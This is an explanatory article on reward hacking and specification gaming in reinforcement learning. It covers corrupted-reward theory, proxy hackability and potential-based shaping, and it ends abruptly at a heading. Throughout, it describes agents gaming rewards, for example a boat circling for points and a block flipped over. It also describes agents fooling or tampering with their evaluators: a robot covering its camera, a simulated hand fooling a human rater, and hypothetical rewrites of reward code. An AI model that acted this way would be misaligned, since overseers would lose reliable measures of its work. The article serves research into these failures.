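# How reward-based learning comes to reward the appearance of success

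## How a reward reaches a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent tries something without being shown the right action, then receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, says the method has been used to create programs that control robots and play Go, Dota and Atari games. Developers of language models use it too.

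An evaluator examines what the agent did and scores it, and that score is the reward. The evaluator may be a person, a trained model, a test program, or a sensor combined with a formula. It cannot score what it fails to detect, so behaviour that only looks like success can earn as much reward as success, and training then strengthens it just as much. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, reports a collection of around 60 examples of this.

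### One step of training

An office-cleaning robot is a convenient example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, uses one throughout. The robot is fictional, and all the misbehaviour the paper describes is a thought experiment.

If someone did train it, a single step would go like this. The office is in some state, meaning the complete facts about it, including the coffee stain under the far desk. The robot has only an observation, a partial description such as the current camera image. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The policy uses the observation to give each available action a probability, and the robot draws an action from those probabilities, such as wiping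 a table. The office changes because of the wiping and because of anything else that happens at the same time, such as someone dropping a sandwich. The evaluator then receives its own partial view of the new state, perhaps through the same camera, and outputs the observed reward. Suppose this reward is 1 if the image contains no mess and 0 if it contains any.

The loop repeats until the end of the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. The total reward is called the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards when computing the return. They multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ to the power *k*, where γ is a little below 1, so early rewards count for more than late ones.

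Then the policy shifts. One of the simplest update rules, from the family of policy-gradient methods, makes this change for every action in the episode:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \hat{G} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for a small step size, *a* for the action, *o* for the observation that preceded it, and Ĝ for the observed return that followed. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the policy more likely to choose *a* on seeing *o*. The return sets how far to move. A larger return pushes the action's probability up more, and because the probabilities must add up to one, actions that get weaker pushes become less likely. Practical algorithms mostly replace Ĝ with the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the policy's average, but the update keeps the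 same form. Another large family of methods uses observed rewards to estimate the return to expect from each action, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

The right-hand side of the rule contains the robot's observations and actions, its current parameters, and the evaluator's numbers. It has no term for whether the office is clean. The designer's goal influenced learning when the designer chose the evaluator, and it can do so again only if a person inspects the result and changes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that developers should log measures of real task performance separately from the training reward, since a rising reward curve shows only that the policy is getting better at earning the implemented reward.

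### Observed reward and true reward

The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a single reward function and a distribution of starting states. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected return. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumes the designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task.

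Dropping that assumption takes two reward functions. The agent trains on the observed reward, while the true reward scores its behaviour by what the designer wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds both into a set of small grid-based test worlds. Each world has an ordinary reward and a second score, the performance function, which the agent never receives. The two differ in four of the eight problems and are identical in the other four. The researchers could write down the performance function because they had made the whole world. In a real office, as Leike and colleagues note, the true reward exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the designer nor the agent has access to it as a formula.

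An invented example with the cleaning robot shows how much the reward a robot receives can differ from the true reward. An episode lasts 100 steps, and cleaning the office takes 60 of them. A robot that cleans earns 1 on each of the remaining 40 steps, for a return of 40. A robot that spends its first step covering its camera lens earns 1 on each of the other 99. If the robot ever tries both, the update rule reinforces covering the lens more than twice as strongly. Discounting increases the ratio between the returns, because covering the lens brings reward sooner than cleaning does. With γ at 0.99, the value Leike and colleagues used for their agents, the returns are about 18 for cleaning and 62 for covering the lens. The undiscounted true reward, which counts the steps in which the office really is clean, is 40 for the robot that cleans and 0 for the robot that covers its lens.

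Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the gap a notation. Write Ṙ(*s*) for the true reward in state *s* and R̂(*s*) for the observed one. A corruption function *C* connects them:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

*C* leaves the true reward unchanged in most states but alters it in corrupt ones. When the lens is covered, *C* turns every true reward, including 0, into 1. This corruption differs from noise, whose errors go in both directions and can average out over many trials. A covered lens always errs upwards, so more data only confirm the wrong figure. The same paper measures performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy available. If no policy can clean the office in fewer than 60 steps, the robot with the covered lens has a regret of 40, however much reward it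 observes.

### Three ways for the number to go wrong

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call everything between the world and the agent's reward the "reward process". It includes the implemented reward function, the equipment that gathers its inputs, and sometimes a channel through which a user can revise the function. Failures differ by which part of this process they involve, and the imaginary cleaning robot example illustrates each kind.

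**The designer rewards the wrong thing.** Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that under ordinary conditions a robot's success at cleaning is proportional to the bleach it uses, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The meter is accurate and nobody has tampered with it, but bleach use is a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the intended outcome, and it tracked cleanliness only while nobody was trying to maximise it. Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans up causes a related problem, since it can make messes in order to clean them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the same kind of failure in a trained agent, a boat that circled in a lagoon collecting points and did not finish its race.

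A proxy that differs from the true reward can be harmless if the two never rank behaviours in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of another imaginary robot, which cleans the rooms of a house. Its true reward is 1 for a clean attic and 2 for a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms. A robot that uses the proxy to choose between these options cleans the attic, although cleaning the other two rooms has a higher true reward. In this example, a proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

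**An evaluator can look for the right thing and still misperceive it.** A designer may want to reward a robot for keeping an office free of mess, but have to rely on a camera to check. The robot could then throw an opaque sheet over a spill. The camera and the formula that counts messes in its image would both work, but the spill would still be there. Amodei and colleagues trace this problem to goals that an agent can only partly observe. The task concerns the condition of the office, but the evidence about that condition is incomplete. The same problem can arise when the evidence comes from people. The robot in their example might hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess. In a real training run that Krakovna and colleagues cite, a simulated hand fooled the human evaluator by hovering between the camera and an object.

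**The agent alters the measuring process.** The robot disables its own vision instead of covering the spill. The reward is always computed in a physical place, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent able to act broadly enough could in principle reach that place. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish between changing the reward function itself, for instance by overwriting its code, and corrupting the information that goes into it. Their example of corrupted information is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. For changed code, they point to a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary programs from inside the game. They suggest that a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score, but they report no agent that did.

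These categories overlap. On a strict reading, a designer who rewards "no mess in the image" has rewarded the wrong thing, and every misperception becomes a badly chosen reward. In another hypothetical example, from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' paper, a robot steps into a shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on reports the maximum. They list this as a sensory error, though the robot's own movement broke the sensor. The division is still useful because the repairs differ. A designer who rewards the use of bleach needs to reward a better quantity, while one whose robot hides spills under sheets needs a better view, perhaps from a second camera or an inspection by hand. Neither repair helps much if the robot can switch the equipment off. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, makes a similar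 point about software. Where an agent can bypass the reward calculation, making the calculation more accurate may be the wrong remedy, and the designer may have to secure the code and hardware that carry it out.

### What researchers call it

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition also covers people, such as a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. Whether a behaviour fits the definition depends on what the designers intended. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which proved pivotal. The move is considered ingenious because the designers wanted the program to win. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on the same spectrum as loopholes and concede that there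 is no objective way to tell them apart. They add that exploiting a loophole is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score.

In reward tampering, an agent raises the observed reward by changing the process that produces it. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 post treats this as one of the challenges within specification gaming. They explain that it arises because designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect its task specification, when any specification has a physical form, as a function stored on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head. In their milder example, an imagined traffic system satisfies its users by nudging them to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

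Other authors define these categories differently, and they disagree most about sensors. One example is a robot that holds a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. In 2017, Leike and colleagues classed a very similar trick as "reward gaming", along with their version of the boat race. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses "reward hacking" as the umbrella term, limits "gaming" to exploiting errors in the reward function, and classes interference with observations as "tampering" instead. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also count the photograph as tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They separate tampering from gaming in their introduction but later describe tampering with inputs as a type of gaming. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "reward hacking" for gaining high reward through any misspecification,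 with no separate category for sensors. Readers have to check what each paper includes under these terms, because two authors can report different amounts of "tampering" from identical behaviour.

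## Why the learner cannot tell false success from real success

A smaller, hypothetical version of the cleaning robot shows the problem in numbers. A room holds four pieces of dirt, and an episode lasts ten steps. At the end of each step, the robot earns 1 if its camera detects no dirt and 0 otherwise. The robot has only two plans. It can clean one piece per step, which earns nothing for the first three steps, while dirt remains, and 1 for each of the other seven, for a total of 7. Or it can cover the camera on the first step and earn 1 on every step, for a total of 10. The designer wanted a clean floor, so the true reward is 7 for cleaning and 0 for covering the camera.

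### What training does to the two plans

Let *p* be the probability that the policy picks covering. The expected returns are then

$$J_{\text{observed}} = 7(1-p) + 10p = 7 + 3p, \qquad J_{\text{true}} = 7(1-p) = 7 - 7p$$

The observed return rises with *p* at a constant rate of 3, while the true return falls at a rate of 7. Every step up the gradient of the observed return therefore raises *p*. Real updates are noisy because they use sampled episodes, but on average they also raise *p*, whatever its current value. At *p* = 0.01, the robot averages an observed return of 7.03 and a true return of 6.93. At *p* = 0.5, it averages 8.5 and 3.5.

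The effect on cleaning is plainer in algorithms that use the advantage in place of the return. At *p* = 0.1 the average return is 7.3. An episode of covering comes out 2.7 above that average, and an episode of cleaning 0.3 below it. So the update now pushes the probability of cleaning down, after an episode in which the robot cleaned the floor perfectly. (All of this assumes that the robot sometimes tries covering the camera, which depends on how it explores.)

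A neural network can easily tell the two situations apart, because one camera image shows a bare floor and the other is black. But the reward after each image is 1, with nothing to mark which one is false. Even if the robot could already identify the false reward, it would receive the same update, because the 3 in the formula comes only from the observed rewards.

The algorithm maximises the wrong number, and the data do not reveal the right one. An obvious fix for the first problem is to build an agent that treats reward only as evidence about what the designer wants. The theory of corrupted rewards is mostly about why such an agent would still fail because the data lack the information it needs.

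### Two worlds with the same rewards

In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues define a corrupt reward Markov decision process as an ordinary one with a corruption function added:

$$\mu = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle$$

The first three symbols stand for the states, the actions and a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. *T* gives the probabilities of moving between states, while Ṙ and *C* are the true reward and the corruption function, as before. The agent sees its state and the observed reward R̂(*s*) = *C*ₛ(Ṙ(*s*)), but never Ṙ(*s*). In the dirt example, each of the ten states specifies how many pieces are left and whether the lens is covered. The observed reward is wrong in the four states where a covered lens hides dirt.

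The paper uses a class of such processes to represent what the agent does not know. The agent may know the class but not which member is the real world. A policy's score is its worst-case regret, meaning its largest regret in any member of the class.

Their No Free Lunch theorem concerns the class that contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. In that class, no policy has a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that inverts the true reward and the corruption together:

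$$\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The two inversions cancel, because feeding the inverted reward into the inverted corruption function gives *C*ₛ(1 − (1 − Ṙ(*s*))), which is the observed reward of the original world. An agent therefore receives the same data in both worlds and has to behave the same way.

In the cleaning robot's mirror world, the designer wants dirt on the floor. The reward there is wrong at every step when the lens is clear, and correct when the lens is covered and dirt lies under it. Any plan with a true return of *G* in the ordinary world has a true return of 10 − *G* in the mirror world.

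| Plan | Observed return | True return, ordinary world | True return, mirror world | Regret, ordinary world | Regret, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Cover the lens | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Choose by coin toss | 8.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The best possible true return is 7 in the ordinary world and 10 in the mirror world, so the two regrets are 7 − *G* and 10 − (10 − *G*). These add up to 7 whatever the robot does, so at least one must be 3.5 or more. The coin toss keeps both at 3.5, half the regret of the worst plan. The general proof is the same sum with letters in place of numbers. Every plan has an average true return of 5 across the two worlds, which fits the paper's blunter summary that without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

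We know that designers don't want a dirty floor, but a robot that learns only from rewards lacks that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem mainly shows that any solution has to start from an assumption about how the two are related.

### An agent that treats reward as evidence

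The paper therefore adds assumptions that should make the problem much easier. The designers have made certain states safe, so the observed reward there is correct. At most *q* of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The agent can travel from any state to any other and stay in any of them. High rewards are also common, with at least half of the risky states having a true reward of 1/2 or more and a matching condition holding at every other reward level.

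Everitt and colleagues then compare two idealised Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each world in the class and update these probabilities as they observe more. One maximises expected observed reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The other, which they call the CR agent, maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. If its evidence suggests that a high reading is probably corrupt, it avoids that state.

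One would expect the CR agent to do well. Yet for any *q* of at least 2 there are classes of worlds, satisfying all these assumptions, in which both agents suffer a long-run regret per step of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{\text{risky}}|}$$

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is close to the worst possible.

Two corrupt states are enough for the proof. Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent can move to any of them in one step. It visits them all, updates its probabilities and settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. Suppose this is the state with the observed reward of 1.0. The data fit equally well with a world in which that state's true reward is 0.1, the state with the observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0, and the other eight observed rewards are correct. In that world, the agent collects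 0.1 per step forever, while an informed agent would collect 1.0, so the regret is 0.9 per step. With a hundred states arranged the same way, the regret rises to 0.99 per step, even though the share of corrupt states falls from 20% to 2%.

Making the agent more suspicious does not solve the problem. An agent that distrusted high readings so much that it settled in the state with the lowest reading would fail in a world where all the readings are correct. The proof for the CR agent requires that, in at least one world of the class, the agent's initial beliefs lead it to judge one state strictly best once it has seen all the rewards. Almost all initial beliefs meet this condition, though some highly uniform ones may not.

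### Why more experience does not help

In most learning problems, an agent corrects its mistakes by gathering more data, but it cannot correct a falsely high reward this way. Everitt and colleagues attribute this to what they call self-observation, meaning that in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns a state's reward only when it is in that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, no other observation contradicts it.

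The paper's smallest example has two states, with observed rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one corrupt state. The true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1). The agent can rule out (1, 0), which would require both observed rewards to be wrong, but the other three possibilities remain however often it visits the states. It therefore cannot find out whether the state that appears better really is. Reports about each state, received while the agent is in the other, would settle the question. Decoupled feedback, one of the remedies the paper proposes, is based on this idea.

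The paper also reports experiments with agents trained on a grid of 25 tiles. A goal tile gave a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. A corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1, only 0.1 more than a goal tile, but its true reward was 0. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the return to expect from each action. After a million steps, they had spent nearly all their time on the corrupt tile. Averaged over 100 runs, their observed reward was about 0.92 per step and their true reward about 0.009, far below the 0.9 available on a goal tile. Raising the number of goal tiles from one to four left both averages almost unchanged.

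Research on corrupted rewards can sound more hopeful than this because much of it assumes that the total corruption is limited. In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, with no states to track. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measures corruption by adding up the largest gap between real and reported reward in each round. In most of its results, regret grows at least in proportion to this total. These results are informative when an attacker can falsify a few hundred rewards out of a million, since the correct rewards eventually outweigh the false ones.

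A covered lens falsifies the reward every time. If the two options are cleaning and covering, the gap for covering is 10 in every episode, so the total corruption after *N* episodes is 10*N*. Always covering the lens produces a regret of 7*N*, so a robot could do this and still satisfy a guarantee that its regret would not exceed the total corruption. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) applies a similar measure to Markov decision processes, where the total can be at most the number of steps, and the covered lens reaches that maximum.

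### Could a designer choose a proxy that never misleads?

If the agent cannot detect a misleading reward, the designer might try to choose one that is imperfect but harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines when this is possible. Its general definition puts policies in place of the sets of rooms in the attic example, so two reward functions are hackable if, for some policies π and π′,

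$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The observed and true rewards in the dirt example are hackable because they rank cleaning the dirt and covering it in opposite orders. This raises the question of whether any useful proxy can avoid ranking two behaviors in the opposite order from the true reward.

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. According to the abstract of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking", two reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. The paper's theorem also allows the case where both functions rank all policies in the same order. Neither case helps the designer much, since a constant reward gives an agent nothing to learn from and a reward that ranks every policy correctly is as good as the true one. Any other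 proxy ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round.

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each combination of state and action is weighted by how often the policy is expected to produce it, with later occurrences discounted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a proof that compares the gradients of two reward functions at any policy. Each gradient is the direction of change that raises that function's return fastest. Unless the two gradients point the same way, some direction raises one return and lowers the other, and a small step in that direction produces a hackable pair. If they point the same way at every policy, the two functions order all policies identically. In the dirt example, increasing *p* raises one return and lowers the other.

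A simplified reward that is harmless when a robot's choices are fixed can become hackable when the robot can randomise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes a house in which cleaning the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen is truly worth 1 each, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot simply picks a set of rooms, the two rewards never rank two sets in opposite orders. If it can randomise, it can clean only the attic, and do so half the time, which scores an average of 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, even though its true reward is half as large.

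The theorem holds even for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and for the set of policies that are almost deterministic. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition to correct the original statement. Gradient training, however, moves through a continuous range of policies. Some continuous ranges are too thin for the theorem to apply, and the original paper gives one example that permits an unhackable proxy and one that does not. A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are combinations of state and action may be one of these unresolved cases.

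The paper stresses that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, so the theorem does not predict that training will go wrong. The paper also calls its definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however small the difference or however unlikely the policies. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, although an agent maximising the proxy would be unlikely to find it.

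Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and propose another. They start from a base policy, which represents the kind of behaviour the designer had in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do.

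The dirt example counts as hacking under this definition too. Let the base policy be a robot that always cleans and never touches its lens. In every state it visits, the observed reward equals the true reward, so their correlation is 1. Optimising the observed reward still reduces the true return from 7 to 0. A designer could have checked the camera against the real floor during any number of ordinary cleaning runs and found no error.

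### What the designer knows

The negative results are worst cases, and the worst case in the theorem about Bayesian agents is rather contrived because it places corruption exactly where the agent has settled. If two of ten states were corrupted at random, the agent's favourite would be among them only one time in five. Everitt and colleagues answer that the agent does prefer the corrupt states in their examples, such as the boat race and the shower. I think theirs is the stronger argument when the agent maximises observed reward, because an error that inflates a state's observed reward also draws the agent to that state.

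 For a CR agent the answer is weaker, since its beliefs could in principle steer it away from suspicious readings.

Designers also know things that the agents in these theorems do not. A designer who realises that the robot can cover its lens can set the reward for a black image to 0. Cleaning still earns 7, so training steers the robot towards cleaning. Everitt and colleagues accept that their results do not apply when the designer knows the exact relation between observed and true reward, because the designer can then write down a correct reward function. But the designer has to anticipate the trick, and a black image is only one way to make a dirty floor look clean.

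Knowing that some states are safe is of limited help. The theorem about Bayesian agents holds for any number of safe states, because its construction gives those states the lowest true reward and they give no information about the risky ones. The authors deliberately did not assume a safe state with a high reward, because the agent could then stay there and the problem would be too easy.

More general knowledge can be enough to tell false rewards from real ones. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corrupt readings stand out as spikes. The designer supplies a measure of distance between states, and two readings clash if they differ by more than the distance allows. The algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with those that clash most with others,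 until no clashes remain among the unmarked states. It then replaces each marked reading with the lowest value that the nearby trusted states permit.

A test of detecting corrupt reward readings used agents trained in a five-by-five grid. The true reward was 10 in the goal corner and fell to 6 at the far edges, but two other corners had a reading of 11 where the true reward was 6. An agent trained on the corrupt readings went to one of those corners, with an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. With detection, the agent reached 64 on both measures, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. In a second grid, where the best route passed through a corrupt tile, the returns were the same and the agent needed about twice as many episodes.

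The method depends on corrupt states clashing more than correct ones, which can easily fail in the dirt example. Suppose the designer measures the distance between two states by the difference in the number of pieces of dirt, plus 0.1 if the lens is covered in one and clear in the other. A room with three pieces of dirt has a reading of 1 when the lens is covered and 0 when it is clear. These two states are only 0.1 apart, so their different readings clash. Neither clashes with any other state, and the same is true for rooms with one, two or four pieces. The algorithm would find four pairs of conflicting readings but could not determine which reading in each pair was wrong, unless somebody specified that the clear-lens reading was correct.

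## Rewards for signs of progress

An agent rewarded only for finished work may never learn anything. The policy-gradient rule multiplies each update by the return, so an agent that fails in every episode, and always gets a return of 0, keeps its initial parameters. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and it learns nothing from the failures before its first success.

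Animal trainers have the same problem. *Shaping*, a university lecture (Parr, 2024), gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch its owner's slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never give it a treat. So the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Psychologists call this shaping, and reinforcement-learning researchers borrowed the word for extra rewards that a designer gives for intermediate steps.

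A dog trainer changes what earns a reward as the dog improves, and at some point stops rewarding visits to the closet. A designer who borrows the method typically writes a reward formula before training and leaves it alone, so the agent keeps earning reward for visits throughout training. If the visits are easy to repeat, the agent may earn more reward from them than from fetching slippers.

### Four agents that collected the signs

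The oldest well-documented case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which describes training an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A beginner that keeps falling over will hardly ever reach the goal by accident, so in their first experiments Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards it but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It gained reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost none when it headed away, and Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had caused the circling.

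Simplified arithmetic shows why circling can earn more than riding to the goal. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre by which it shortens its distance to the goal, and loses nothing when the distance grows. A direct ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 60 metres further away on the other, so each lap earns about 60 points. After seventeen laps, the circling bicycle has earned more than the direct ride, and it can keep circling. A bonus for reaching the goal only increases the number of laps needed to overtake the direct ride. Discounting future rewards favours the direct ride, which earns about three times as many points per metre travelled, but the agent would have to discount quite heavily for the direct ride to be worth more overall.

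Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recount a similar story, which they heard from other researchers, about a soccer-playing robot. Because possession matters in soccer, the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Each touch earned reward and losing contact carried no penalty, so the robot could break contact and touch the ball again. The mechanism is the same as in the bicycle example, but this anecdote carries less weight because it is second-hand, while the people who ran the bicycle experiment described their own mistake.

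The boat is the most famous of these cases. In 2016 OpenAI was using its Universe software to train agents on many games, including CoastRunners, a boat race. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But they score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

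The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps so that it reached them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone can get by completing the course in the normal way. So the agent had not fallen into a bad habit that more training would have cured. By the measure OpenAI had chosen, circling really was better than racing. The post describes one game and gives no details of the training, so it establishes that this can happen, and says little about how often. (Leike and colleagues later rebuilt the race as a gridworld, where they could measure the failure.)

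OpenAI trained the boat on the game's own score, which gave points for hitting targets. The game's makers had written that score for human players, the vast majority of whom, as OpenAI remarks, would try to complete the course anyway. Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing to circling. This is slightly too simple, because OpenAI did not add the points to a reward for finishing. A designer who suspects a shaping reward can remove it and still have the reward for the task itself, but without the targets the boat would have had little or nothing to learn from.

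In the Lego task, from an experiment that Popov and colleagues published in 2017, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. A bottom face that stays high off the table without the arm's support is a good sign that the block is resting on something. The agent instead flipped the red block upside down. If the two blocks are equally tall, the bottom face of an overturned block is as high above the table as that of a stacked block, so both outcomes earn the same reward. Knocking the block over is also much easier than picking it up and placing it accurately.

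In all of these cases, the evaluators accurately measured what the designers had specified, so nobody was deceived and a perfect sensor would have changed nothing. The bicycle did head for the goal during half of each lap, the robot touched the ball, the boat hit its targets, and the bottom of the red block was as high as the reward function registered.

### Making the agent pay the bonus back

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent was rewarded for riding toward the goal but not penalized for riding away. The obvious fix is to penalize riding away at the same rate. Ng and colleagues generalized this fix in a theorem.

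The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal. The agent still receives the reward for the task itself, the base reward, and on each move from a state *s* to a state *s*′ it also receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. A move to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and the move back costs about as much.

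To see what the bonuses add up to over a whole episode, take a path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *sₙ*, and discount each bonus as the return does:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big( \gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle of the path appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. The γ in the definition of *F* makes these pairs cancel exactly, leaving only the terms for the two ends. With γ = 1, the sum is Φ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s*₀). If the path is a closed loop, *sₙ* is the same state as *s*₀, so the agent earns nothing, however long the loop is and whichever states it passes through.

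Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to five places in a row, with the goal at the end. Each step earns a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. There is no discounting and no time limit. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 to the reward for each forward step before the one into the goal. Alternatively, the designer could give the five places potentials of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9, which adds 3 for the same forward steps but subtracts 3 for each step back.

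| | Base reward only | Plus 3 for each step forward | Plus potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| A lap: one forward, one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the first place | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the plain bonus, a lap adds 3 in bonuses and subtracts 2 in step penalties, for a net reward of 1. The bicycle can always ride to the goal afterwards, so doing another lap first always increases the total reward, and the best plan never reaches the goal. When the bonuses are differences in potential, they cancel over a lap, and the net reward is -2, as it was before the designer added any bonuses. The direct ride gains 9 in bonuses, the difference between the potentials at its start and end.

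The same sum gives a short proof that potentials do not change which policy is best. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) shrinks to zero and the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen's version of the proof considers single decisions. The best return the agent can expect after taking an action in state *s* falls by Φ(*s*) for every available action, so the best action remains the best.

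Adding potential differences to a base reward gives the agent more to learn from, and the combined reward is an unhackable proxy for the base reward, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines "unhackable".

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any change to the reward that does not fit the formula may make a worse policy come out best, apart from harmless rescalings such as multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Many bonuses that do not fit the formula do no harm in a particular task, but the designer has no general guarantee. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known "bugs" in shaping to such bonuses.

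When episodes end, the final term Φ(*sₙ*) must be the same wherever the agent ends up. This holds in Klassen's example because every path ends at the goal. If a time limit ends the episode instead, an agent can gain by being in a state with high potential when time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes that gain.

### What a potential does for learning

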